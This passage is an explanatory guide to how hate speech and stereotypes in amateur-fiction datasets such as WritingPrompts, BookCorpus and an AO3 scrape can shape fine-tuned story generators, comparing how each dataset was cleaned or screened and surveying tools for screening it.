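# Bias and hate speech in language models fine-tuned on stories from online writing communities

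## Story datasets from writing communities, and what can be wrong with them

A story generator is a program that writes fiction in response to a prompt, such as "a lighthouse keeper finds a letter addressed to her grandmother". Most current ones are language models, neural networks that produce text one word at a time. Developers usually take an existing model and train it further on stories, which are plentiful on websites where amateurs publish their fiction. A collection scraped from such a site is a writing-community dataset. The best known is WritingPrompts, which Angela Fan and colleagues released in 2018. It comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories.

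Some of those stories may be hateful, and many may rely on stereotypes about women or foreigners. The effects of fine-tuning explain why this matters even to someone who only wants a model that writes well.

### From next-word prediction to stories

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace the language model back to the engineer Claude Shannon's 1940s work on predicting the next word of a message. Early systems counted how often one word followed another in a body of text, such as "me" after "call". A neural network replaces these counts with a statistical approximation, so it can give a probability even to a sequence that never occurred in its training text, and it can take into account far more than one or two earlier words. To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling settings, such as temperature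 (how strongly the program favours likely words), control how it picks.

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model, called the base model, further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) took GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, and fine-tuned it on WritingPrompts. They joined each prompt and its story into one string, with a different marker before each. Their largest training set had about 166 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 230,000 prompt-story pairs.

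The training program goes through each string token by token, compares the model's probabilities with the token the human author wrote, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. For a prompt x and a story y, the training maximises log p(y | x), the sum of the log probabilities of the story's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. After training, the user supplies a new prompt, the program adds the marker that opens a story, and the model continues from there.

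In an invented example, the prompt is about a ship in a storm, and the story so far reads "The captain gripped the rail, and she". Suppose the base model gives "shouted" a probability of 6% and "wept" a probability of 1%. If men in the fine-tuning stories shout during storms and women weep, fine-tuning might change those figures to 3% and 5%. The change would come from small adjustments over several thousand sentences, without anyone writing a rule that women are weak. The same adjustments also teach the model that stories contain dialogue and that captains give orders. Fine-tuning only trains the model to predict the author's next word, and that objective doesn't distinguish craft from prejudice.

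Developers still train models on stories from writing communities. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by next-word prediction on 25,000 WritingPrompts stories, which they chose by Reddit users' scores. These scores show which stories users liked, not whether a story demeans anyone. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) used WritingPrompts in a later stage of training that rewards the model for varied stories. They also filtered the dataset by votes, then removed similar prompts and balanced the genres, styles and tones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on pairs of an instruction and a book excerpt so that it would write in the style and voice of a named living author. If such training can teach a model one author's voice, it probably also teaches a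 model the habits of a whole forum.

### A warning about WritingPrompts

DeLucia and colleagues were mainly interested in sampling settings, but their paper, which first appeared in 2020 and was published at a workshop in August 2021, includes a warning about the data. They had not examined WritingPrompts for hate speech or gender bias, and they knew of nobody who had. They also released their code without an output filter, a program that blocks unacceptable text before it reaches the user.

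The warning means that nobody had screened WritingPrompts, that is, examined it for hateful or stereotyped content. It does not mean that the dataset is full of hate. Screening is different from the cleaning that almost every dataset goes through. DeLucia and colleagues cleaned theirs by dropping prompts that lacked the forum's standard tag, which removed stories set in an established fictional universe, and by cutting stories to three lengths. Neither step depended on how the stories portray people.

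One observation by DeLucia and colleagues makes the missing filter look more serious. They tried a setting that favours stories tied closely to the prompt over stories that would be likely after any prompt. For a prompt S, it selects the story T with the highest value of log p(T | S) − λ log p(T), where λ sets the strength of the correction. As λ rose, and noticeably around 0.2 and 0.35, they saw more cursing, more violence, and more jokes about sex and dark subjects. This was an impression from reading outputs, not a count. They had no firm explanation, but guessed that intense subjects are less probable than tame ones, so subtracting the ordinary probability favours them. Human judges rated the stories at λ = 0.2 as more interesting and more relevant to the prompt than those at lower settings. A developer who adjusted the model for interest alone could therefore get rougher stories from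 the same data without intending to.

DeLucia and colleagues' second argument was that stereotyped stories are also dull. A heroine who waits to be rescued just because heroines usually do, for example, is already familiar to readers. This gives developers who care only about quality a reason to care about bias.

This argument assumes that readers want to be surprised, and many apparently do not. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied logs of people generating fiction with a chatbot and found that they were drawn to generic plots and repetition, sometimes asking for nearly the same story for months. They argue that predictability is not necessarily a fault in a genre such as erotica. If they are right, stereotypes will not disappear from story generators just because they are dull, since some users will be content with them. The argument also doesn't apply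 to hate speech, which can be vivid, so the case against both has to rest on the harm they do to people.

### Hate speech, toxicity and stereotype

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Toxicity is a broader label that can also cover insults, profanity, threats and sexual content. Many automatic tools use this broader label. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be toxic or hateful. A love scene or dialogue with swearing may get a high toxicity score even if it contains no hate speech.

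A stereotype is a systematic link between a group and certain traits or roles, such as women with weakness. One story about a timid woman doesn't make a stereotype, but ten thousand stories in which the women are timid and the men are not do contain one. Someone who reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and never notice the pattern. Fiction is well suited to carrying such links. Roland and So draw on the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's observation that a character's name refers to no actual person but does signal a type of person, by region, gender, ethnic group or class. When a story links a trait to the name, it also links that trait, to some degree, to the type.

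A story depicts hate when a character voices it, but endorses hate only if the story as a whole promotes it. Roland and So, drawing on the literary theorist James Phelan, describe readers as following characters who pursue their own ends while remaining aware that an author invented those characters for a purpose. What the characters say and do is depiction, and whether the story endorses it depends on the author's purpose.

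A story can depict hate speech without endorsing it. If a villain tells his soldiers that the people across the river are vermin, his speech taken alone is hate speech, and a toxicity classifier that sees only the speech will probably give it a high score. Whether the story endorses his hate depends on the rest of the plot. It doesn't if the plot shows what such speeches lead to, but if the people across the river turn out to be exactly as he described them, the villain begins to look like the author's mouthpiece.

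Another example is a novel set in Alabama in 1935 in which a shopkeeper uses a racial slur. If the slur appears only in the shopkeeper's dialogue, this is again depiction, and a writer might reasonably think the scene would be false without it. If the slur appears in the narration, the reader has to work out whether the author shares the narrator's views, since a narrator of that time and place might well talk like that. A reviewer can use the definitions to decide what to ask, but has to read the book to find the answer.

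The last case contains no rude words. A refugee family moves into a village, and things start to go missing. The one neighbour who defended the family is found dead, and the village is happy again once the family has gone. Each sentence could pass a toxicity classifier, yet the story encourages readers to despise refugees. It is hate speech because it demeans people for belonging to a group, and the story endorses the hatred it contains. A reviewer who relied on toxicity scores might remove the historical novel and keep this story.

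The text used for fine-tuning carries no record of the author's purpose, so training on a villain's speech makes its words more likely in much the same way as training on a story about refugees makes that story's words more likely. Context gives some protection, since the model learns the villain's words as what follows "the warlord sneered". But the model may still produce them elsewhere, even if the author meant well. A stereotype may also be stronger in the model's output than in the training data, which is called bias amplification.

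### What people ask story generators for

Judging from logs of real conversations, this problem seems to affect more than a few hobbyists, though how many people it affects depends on what one counts.

The best public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to classify the 573,453 English conversations in the first release, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. They found requests for fiction in 34% of them, using a broad definition that includes roleplay and "what if" questions. On a sample they labelled by hand, the model's precision was 97% (the share of conversations marked as fiction that were fiction) and its recall was 94% (the share of the fiction that it found). But 2% of the fiction users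 account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when they counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

Of the fiction conversations, 49% were requests for fan fiction, meaning stories about characters from existing books, games or shows, and 27% were sexually explicit. Both figures are probably underestimates, since the sorting missed more of these conversations than it wrongly included. WildChat labels 35% of the fiction conversations as toxic, compared with about 7% of the others, because one of two toxicity classifiers flagged at least one turn. The label does not distinguish sexual content from hate, and so much of the fiction is erotica that the 35% cannot serve as an estimate of hate speech.

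Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied a later and larger release and counted single prompts instead of whole conversations. They identified 275,635 story prompts, or 10.8% of English prompts of at least 20 words, though with a precision of 78%, about a fifth of these were not story prompts. They classed 43.5% of the story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% across WildChat, in a category that included fetish content and body humour as well as sex. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in unit, period and what they count as a story. Both found that explicit requests are far more common in fiction than elsewhere.

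Neither gives the share for chatbot users in general. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with a sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users and found that WildChat had a high share of unusually active and proficient users. Requests to generate text, a category wider than fiction, grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of WildChat conversations between the start and the end of the study period, but only from 6.1% to 11.6% of Copilot's. For someone vetting a story generator, the mix of requests within fiction is probably more useful than fiction's share of all chat. Fan fiction makes up about half of the fiction in the first WildChat release, but DeLucia and colleagues left it out of their training data. Users will therefore ask a model fine-tuned on that data for kinds of stories the data did not cover.

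They may also be refused less often there. Deshmukh and colleagues checked for refusals with a guard model, a language model trained to judge prompts or outputs against a written content policy. OpenAI's models refused about 23% of the explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others. GPT-2 fine-tuned on forum stories had not been trained to refuse anything.

### Who can come to harm

Readers are the people most obviously at risk, and some are young. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of teenagers on the roleplay service Character.AI, describes users aged 13, 14 and 16 who build characters and write scenes with them. Some also use Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. A 14-year-old who receives a story in which every girl is helpless, or every foreigner is a crook, may have no reason to see a pattern in it, and there may be nobody else to point it out. On a forum, other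 people can read a story and object to it. Gupta and colleagues describe a reader who directs and reads a story with no other person involved, though they stress that nobody knows how much of this fiction people later share.

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Reddit users describe Character.AI as a help against writer's block and as something like a partner that contributes ideas and moves a story forward. A stuck writer who accepts a suggestion also accepts its assumptions. If the model suggests that a female captain weeps, the scene appears under the writer's name, though the writer may never have decided that she should. Roland and So note that researchers have begun to compare prose written with and without a model's help to see whether models steer writers towards stereotypes.

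The stories can also affect the people they demean, who may never have used a story generator and have no say in its training data or settings. Both studies of Character.AI show who uses such tools and what for. The users include teenagers and writers with writer's block, who would be exposed to whatever a model had learned from an unscreened dataset. Neither study measured harm from hateful or stereotyped stories, and Character.AI is not known to be a model fine-tuned on forum fiction.

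## Checking whether a dataset was ever screened

Anyone vetting a story generator should first find out whether somebody has already searched its training stories for hate. Any evidence will be in the paper that introduced the dataset, the dataset card (the descriptive page on a hosting site such as Hugging Face) or the cleaning code. A quick way to check is to list every cleaning step and ask whether it could have removed a hateful or stereotyped story. Most steps could not, because they target bots, markup or duplicates.

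The search can end in three ways, which are easy to confuse. Nobody may have examined the dataset, somebody may have examined it and found hate that is still there, or somebody may have screened all of it for hate or stereotypes and removed or labelled what they found. An unexamined dataset could be fairly clean, and a screened one can still contain hate because checks miss things. Collectors may also have run a check without documenting it, but nobody can then say what it removed, so for vetting purposes the dataset counts as unexamined.

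### WritingPrompts, step by step

For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected three years of prompts and stories from r/WritingPrompts through Reddit's API. The resulting dataset has 303,358 stories, averaging about 735 words. They describe the cleaning in one sentence, which says they removed automated bot posts, deleted posts, special announcements, comments from moderators, and stories shorter than 30 words.

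None of these steps screened the stories for hate speech. Removing bot posts, announcements and moderators' comments left the fiction unchanged, because none of those are stories. The 30-word minimum would remove a reply that consisted of a single slur, but only because it was short, and it would remove a one-line compliment for the same reason. Some of the deleted posts were presumably missing because a moderator had taken them down or an author had reconsidered, and a few of those may have been hateful. But Fan and colleagues did not choose which posts these were, because other people had already deleted them.

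For their own experiments, Fan and colleagues also limited stories to 1,000 words and replaced every word that occurs ten times or fewer with a marker for an unknown word. This would remove a very rare slur, but a common one would easily remain in the story vocabulary of 104,960 words. The word replacement was a setting of their model and didn't change the stories themselves, so it doesn't carry over when a developer fine-tunes a newer model on them.

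A word limit can even make matters worse. Suppose a character in a 1,500-word story makes bigoted remarks from the first page and gets his comeuppance at the end. If the developer cuts the story at 1,000 words, the model trains on the remarks without the ending that showed the author didn't endorse them.

None of the cleaning steps for WritingPrompts targeted hate or stereotypes, which is consistent with the 2020 warning that nobody was known to have examined the dataset for either.

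### Why forum rules are not screening

Fan and colleagues also mention a forum rule that stories must "avoid general profanity and inappropriate content", which could be mistaken for a filter on the dataset. They list it with the rules that a story must have at least 30 words and must be inspired by the prompt. They report enforcing only the minimum length themselves and left the other rules to the forum's moderators.

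Even perfect enforcement of a rule like this would leave much of the bias in the stories. The story about the refugee family in the village contains no profanity, and a moderator who judges one post at a time won't notice a stereotype.

It is also unclear how well the moderators enforce the rule. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled a large collection of human judgments of creative work, including 333,834 comments that moderators removed from r/WritingPrompts. They could recover the original text of only 414 of these comments, about one in 800. The rest may have been hate, advertising or stories that broke some rule about format. With so few of the removed texts available, nobody can calculate the precision or recall of moderation as a hate filter.

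Another check is to search the files for moderators' removal notices. Spangher and colleagues found that many low-scoring "stories" in their own scrape were the standard notice that moderators post when they remove something, and they dropped 1,957 entries for that reason. If a copy of a dataset still contains these notices, whoever prepared it either skipped the cleaning step that should have caught them or did it badly.

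### BookCorpus, where somebody looked

BookCorpus consists of free, self-published novels from the ebook site Smashwords. Its makers collected them to match films with books, but others used the dataset to train some of the most influential early language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) supplied its missing documentation by filling in a datasheet, a standard set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and what people should use it for. A dataset's makers normally fill in the datasheet, but Bandy and Vincent did it years later as outsiders.

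The dataset's collectors had described no cleaning steps, and their scraping program was not available, so Bandy and Vincent could say very little about cleaning. They inferred from the files that someone had processed the text somehow, because some books lacked the usual front matter and contractions had been split into two words.

One question on a datasheet is whether the data could offend or threaten someone who viewed it directly. To answer it, Bandy and Vincent searched the sentences for words on a widely used list of obscenities. They found 984,028 matches, about 1.3% of the dataset's 74 million sentences, and then read a random sample. It contained mild swearing ("oh, shit." occurs 250 times), pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs. They call this preliminary evidence and point out that a listed word does not by itself make a sentence offensive. The 1.3% figure is therefore not the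 rate of hate speech, and the true rate could be higher, since a hateful sentence need not contain a listed word.

They also came across a romance that Smashwords tags with "alpha male" and "submissive female", and they warn that a model trained on many such books could reproduce gender stereotypes. This is one book, and they did not measure how common such books are, but romance is the largest genre in BookCorpus, with 26% of the books.

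Somebody has therefore examined BookCorpus and found hate in it. It has a worse record than WritingPrompts because somebody looked, and this evidence doesn't show that it is the worse dataset. A developer who replaced BookCorpus with WritingPrompts because of the slurs would not know whether the new dataset had fewer of them.

The history of BookCorpus also suggests that a website's own rules may not keep explicit text out of a dataset. By default, Smashwords hides adult erotica from its public listings. Bandy and Vincent scraped the listings with this filter on and found 411,826 books, while Smashwords reported more than 565,000. They think the filter explains most of the gap. The original collectors of BookCorpus do not mention turning it off. If they left it on, pornographic dialogue got into the dataset despite the filter.

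Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 that the collectors had reported, and a few books appear five times. Removing duplicates affects how much hate a model trains on, even though it is not screening, because a model trains five times as often on a hateful book that has five copies in the dataset.

### A screened dataset and a filtered one

Du and Chilton (2023) screened the stories in *STORYWARS*, which they collected from storywars.net, a site (since closed) where users wrote stories together, a chapter at a time. They ran two toxicity classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and the open-source program Detoxify, and removed what these flagged as toxic, sexual, threatening, insulting, hateful towards a group's identity or about self-harm.

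There is no way to tell how much hate the toxicity classifiers removed. Du and Chilton began with about 76,000 stories and ended with 40,135, but they also removed stories that were not in English, were so garbled that GPT-2 gave them a very low probability, were very short, or had very low user ratings. They don't report how many stories each step removed. The classifiers may have removed 500 stories or 20,000, which would suggest very different things about the site. Their account of the cleaning also gives no thresholds for the classifiers and no estimate of how often they were wrong. Because toxicity classifiers don't look for patterns across stories, STORYWARS has been screened for toxicity but not for stereotypes.

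FairyTailor is a tool for writing illustrated children's stories with a language model. Bensaid, Martino and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned its first version on WritingPrompts, and they knew that the stories needed filtering for children. They cut each story at 1,000 words and removed offensive words. They then scored every story with a model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and kept only those scoring above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filtering left 35,000 of about 300,000 stories.

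This filter is strict, but it selects for cheerfulness, and a cheerful story can still be hateful. The refugee story might pass because its village is happy at the end, while a sad story about a child who suffers racist bullying would probably fail. Removing offensive words is arguably worse than doing nothing, because deleting a slur from a hateful sentence leaves the contempt in the rest of the sentence and removes the word that would have helped a later reviewer find it.

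The result disappointed Bensaid and colleagues too. They describe the first version's text as often inappropriate and dark, and they report that many of the Reddit stories were still unsuitable for a young audience after filtering had removed nearly nine tenths of the dataset. They dropped WritingPrompts and trained the final version only on children's books they had picked by hand from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. This is not a finding of hate speech in WritingPrompts. A story can be unsuitable for children because of violence, sex or despair, and they don't say how many stories they read or what was wrong with them. The replacement books may contain stereotypes, given the age of many out-of-copyright children's books.

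### Later scrapes of the same forum

Much of the newer work uses fresh scrapes or modified copies of existing datasets, each with its own history. The dataset descriptions can mislead a reader looking for signs of screening.

Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, used a profanity filter to reject some of their model's sentences before a user saw them. They did not apply it to the training data, which combined BookCorpus with 140,000 stories they had scraped and stripped of links, usernames and formatting. The model could therefore learn from any text the filter was meant to catch.

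A dataset described as "curated" may also not have been screened for hate speech. Damani and colleagues use the word for their WritingPrompts stories, but the only curation they describe is the selection by readers' scores. Later in training, they had a judge model compare pairs of generated stories on fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance, and a well-told hateful story could do well on all five.

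Spangher and colleagues made one of the larger recent scrapes, with about 993,000 stories, and used it to train models that predict readers' preferences. They removed bots, very short texts, duplicates and removal notices, but describe no check for toxicity. They did apply a rough check to a collection of Reddit jokes in the same project, dropping posts marked "not safe for work" or matching a list of word patterns. They filtered the stories to stop a preference model from learning irrelevant clues, and a leftover removal notice was a more obvious problem for that purpose than a hateful story.

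*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares human and machine stories for just 44 prompts. The researchers cleaned the stories by hand, and with so few, someone may well have read them all. But the cleaning was meant to remove duplicates and text that isn't part of the story, such as an author's note, so it doesn't show that anyone checked for prejudice. A person already reading the stories could have done that too with little extra effort.

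Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained their model in two phases, the first of which taught it to predict text from 150 books from BookCorpus and Project Gutenberg. Of this material, they screened only the BookCorpus passages for toxicity, according to the paper's appendix. They used Detoxify and removed any passage that scored above 0.2 for explicit content or above 0.6 for obscene or toxic content. The main part of the paper describes toxicity screening as part of the cleaning process for the books, so a reader would naturally assume that it covered the Gutenberg books too.

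The paper describes no toxicity check for the Reddit material, which was added in the second phase. The researchers filtered it by votes, balanced the genres, and used a language model to reject prompts that the model could not sensibly answer, such as a request to write about a picture. The toxicity screening therefore covered one of the two sources of books and none of the Reddit text.

The lack of screening matters less here because, in the second phase, the model wrote its own stories instead of training on those by Reddit users. It responded to 3,000 prompts and received rewards for variety and quality. An offensive premise could still get through in a prompt, and the reward for keeping to the prompt would have favored stories that went along with it. But this gives offensive content much less opportunity to influence the model than training on hundreds of thousands of unscreened stories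 would.

The screening has gaps. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos list no separate threshold for attacks on groups, so the filter removed hate speech only if it scored as toxic, obscene or explicit. They also screened passages of 500 to 800 tokens rather than whole books, so the filter can remove a villain's hateful speech but keep quieter chapters in which the story proves him right. They report that 0.6% of the passages were removed as duplicates, but not what share was removed for toxicity.

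It also isn't clear which copy of WritingPrompts they had. They cite the 2018 dataset and filter it by votes, but Du and Chilton's table of story datasets lists WritingPrompts as having no human ratings. Presumably somebody had added the votes later or scraped the forum again. A check on one copy doesn't cover another, so a vetter should count the stories before relying on its documentation. The original has 272,600 stories for training, 15,620 for validation and 15,138 for testing. Bandy and Vincent checked copies of BookCorpus in the same way, by word count. One set of files matched the published count exactly, while another, with a separate file for each book, fell more than 170 million words short.

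### The 2025 scrape of Archive of Our Own

In April 2025, a Hugging Face user called nyuuzyou was found to have posted a scrape of Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit fan fiction site. According to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in the fan history wiki Fanlore, the website PaperDemon broke the news on 15 April. By 23 April, the datasets had been deleted or disabled after copyright complaints, but Fanlore also records that nyuuzyou had made a further upload by then. A vetter may therefore still encounter a model trained on a copy.

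The dataset's documentation mostly lists its contents. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes about 12.6 million publicly available works, collected by going through the site's ID numbers from 1 to 63,200,000. Each entry has the full text with its title, author, characters, relationships, tags and warnings. nyuuzyou's announcement, *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, adds that the works are in more than 40 languages and presents the labels writers gave their own works as an attraction. Neither the card's summary nor the announcement mentions checking the works for hate or stereotypes.

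Authors' labels can't replace screening, because authors write them to help readers find or avoid stories. They still give a reviewer more to go on than WritingPrompts does, and could help in deciding where to look first. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sorts AO3 tags into categories and lists "Racism" as an example of a tag for a story's theme. An author who uses that tag has probably written a story about racism, and quite likely against it. An author who shares the prejudice is unlikely to label it. A developer who deleted every story with the tag might therefore remove some of the most thoughtful treatments of the subject and leave the racist stories in place.

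Johnson and colleagues also give a good example of honest documentation. They collected a small set of long AO3 stories for testing how well models judge similarity, and they state outright that they did not screen for or remove explicit content, adding that most of the stories are not marked as explicit. It takes one sentence, and it spares the next user from guessing. (Whether authors gave permission is a separate question, which Johnson and colleagues settled by asking each of them.)

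Some fan-fiction datasets contain no stories. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, by trentmkelly, contains labels and identifiers for about 13 million works. It lists training generative models as one of its purposes and includes instructions for fetching the data. Anyone who follows them creates a new dataset, and the card for the labels can't be used to check how that person cleaned the text.

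### The datasets compared

In the table, "not examined" means that the people who prepared the data describe no check for hate. The table has no column for stereotypes because, apart from Bandy and Vincent's remark about one romance, none of these research teams describes looking for them.

| Dataset | What the cleaning removed | Check for hate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts, 2018 (Fan and colleagues) | Bots, deleted posts, announcements, moderators' comments, very short stories | None | Not examined |
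| WritingPrompts as cut for FairyTailor (Bensaid and colleagues) | Offensive words, stories without a strongly positive tone, text after 1,000 words | Deletion of single words | Filtered but not screened; many stories still unsuitable for children |
| BookCorpus (Bandy and Vincent) | Not documented | Word list and a sample read in 2021 | Examined and found to contain slurs |
| BookCorpus passages, 2026 (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos) | Non-English text, front and back matter, duplicates, flagged passages | Detoxify | Screened for toxicity |
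| Gutenberg passages and Reddit prompts, 2026 (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos) | Duplicates in both; non-English text in the books; unpopular or unanswerable prompts | None | Not examined |
| STORYWARS (Du and Chilton) | Non-English, garbled, short, low-rated and flagged stories | OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify | Screened for toxicity; number removed unknown |
| Reddit scrape, 2020 (Nichols and colleagues) | Links, usernames, formatting | None on the training data | Not examined |
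| Reddit scrape, 2026 (Spangher and colleagues) | Bots, short texts, duplicates, removal notices | None | Not examined |
| AO3 scrape, 2025 (nyuuzyou) | No cleaning mentioned in the card's summary | None mentioned; authors' own tags and warnings | Not examined |

### Questions the documentation should answer

Most of these questions adapt the datasheet approach to fiction. If the answer to one isn't in the documentation, the vetter should ask the people who prepared the data, and treat silence as a "no".

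1. Which copy of the dataset is this, and do its counts match the ones its collectors published?
2. Which site did the stories come from, in which years, and what did that site forbid, hide or delete at the time?
3. What did each cleaning step remove, and how many stories did it take out?
4. Did anyone look for hate speech in the training text itself, as opposed to the model's output? If so, did they cover every source or only some?
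5. Which tool did they use, in which version, and with what threshold for each category?
6. Did they judge whole stories, passages or single words, and how did they treat slurs in dialogue?
7. Did people read a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged stories, and how often did they disagree with the tool?
8. Did they delete what they found, label it or leave it in?
9. Did anyone look for stereotypes across the whole collection, and about which groups?
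10. If authors supplied tags or warnings, has anyone compared these with the stories?
11. What do the collectors say they did not check, and has anyone else examined the dataset since?

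## Searching the stories for hate speech

If nobody has screened a dataset, the vetter has to do it. The training part of WritingPrompts has 272,600 stories, so software has to narrow them down before people read any. The vetter writes a policy that defines hate, splits long stories into passages, scores each passage, and combines the scores into one result per story. The vetter then chooses a threshold above which a story is flagged and has people read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged stories. This reading is necessary because hate speech is probably rare in such a dataset, and when it is rare, even a good tool flags several harmless stories for every hateful one.

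### Writing a policy for fiction

The policy is about a page of instructions for the person or program that judges the stories. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, wrote one for old books and newspapers they wanted to use as training data. Each text gets separate scores from 0 to 3 for race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A text scores 0 if it mentions a stereotype objectively, 1 if it implies a prejudice, 2 if it states one clearly but without aggression, and 3 if it openly promotes hatred of a group or calls for violence.

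The scale separates mentioning a prejudice from promoting it, but the score doesn't depend on who is speaking, so the villain's speech about vermin would get a 3 even in a story that condemns him. A policy for fiction therefore needs to cover both how strongly a passage demeans a group and whether the story as a whole supports that view.

Rules for labelling toxic language in online discussion need changes before they fit stories. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities around romance games, counts a slur as toxic when the writer uses it to describe a person or group, but not when the writer quotes it to object to it. That rule is worth copying, but another counts insults aimed at fictional characters as toxic because such insults affect how fans treat each other. Characters in stories insult each other all the time, so this rule would flag most of their quarrels.

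Under a hypothetical policy for a story dataset, reviewers might flag any passage in which a character or the narrator demeans people for belonging to a group, with or without slurs, and ignore swearing, sex and violence unrelated to a group. They would label each flagged story "depicts", "endorses" or "unclear". A story endorses the hate if its events prove the bigot right or if the narration presents the victims' suffering as something to enjoy. The "unclear" label is useful because some stories are ambiguous, and reviewers who have to choose between the other two labels will hide their doubts.

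### The tools, and which of them are still available

The simplest method is to search the stories for a list of slurs, usually with patterns that also catch disguised spellings, such as an asterisk in place of a vowel. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of methods used on software developers' forums, describes such patterns as fast and inexpensive but bad at handling context and irony, and whoever writes them has to foresee every disguise. In one case where context mattered, Arnett and colleagues kept finding a common insult for women in a set of historical newspapers, where it always referred to a female dog or another animal.

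*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages on the social network Parler, counts every message with at least one term from a word list as hate speech. Applied to fiction, this rule would flag the novel set in 1935 and miss the refugee story. A word list is still worth running because it needs very few resources and a reviewer can see exactly which word caused a match.

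Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled. The best known is Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A developer sends it a text and receives scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and criticises researchers who take the toxicity score as a measure of hate speech. The identity-attack score is a closer proxy for hate speech, but it does not measure it directly.

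Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective API. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until 31 December 2026, Jigsaw accepted no new usage requests after February, and it won't help users move to another tool. Existing users can still score texts in early December, but it makes little sense to start screening a dataset with Perspective then, because nobody could use it to repeat the work in January.

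Its scores were hard to repeat even before that, because Jigsaw retrained the model without labelling the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and about 200 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Detoxify, the most widely used free alternative, runs on the user's own computer. Its makers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". In the Parler study, a demand to catch some people and throw them all in prison scored 0.51, and a call to boycott Amazon scored 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, Detoxify would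 flag the first of these, and it would also flag much similar dialogue in fiction, such as a sheriff's lines in a western.

Guard models check a text against a written policy that the user supplies. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how one of them, Google's ShieldGemma, calculates the probability that the text breaks the policy. The model gives the answers "Yes" and "No" raw scores y and n, and the probability of a violation is e^y / (e^y + e^n). The usual threshold is 0.5. ShieldGemma's standard hate speech policy names racial slurs, which leaves it unclear how the model should treat a slur that members of a group use among themselves.

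Some guard models have a fixed policy, which a vetter should read before relying on the result. WildGuard has a category for toxic language and hate speech but no definition of it. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues built guard models for *DynaGuard* (2025) that apply any policy the user writes and can explain their verdicts. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which the user chooses the categories and sensitivity for each request, so a creative-writing site could switch off the filter for political content.

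Two recent comparisons show which guard models researchers were using this autumn. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tests GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral, which accept a supplied policy, and Qwen3Guard, which has a built-in one. It also gives its policy to three general-purpose language models that anyone can download. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains how to replace Llama Guard 4's built-in policy with a custom one.

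| Tool | What it judges by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Listed words and spellings | Free to copy |
| Perspective API | Jigsaw's definition of toxicity | Closes on 31 December; no new users |
| Detoxify | Labels from Jigsaw's competitions | Free to download |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Thirteen fixed categories | Free online, but the model behind it may change |
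| Qwen3Guard | Built-in policy | Free to download |
| Llama Guard 4 | Built-in policy, which the user can replace | Free to download |
| ShieldGemma, DynaGuard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Shieldstral | Policy supplied by the user | Free to download |

For fiction, a model that accepts a supplied policy is the best choice, because it is the only kind of tool to which a vetter can explain the difference between depicting hate speech and endorsing it. The vetter should use stories that people have already labelled to check whether the model applies this distinction correctly, and should save the exact model and the exact wording of the policy. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

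### Splitting the stories and combining the scores

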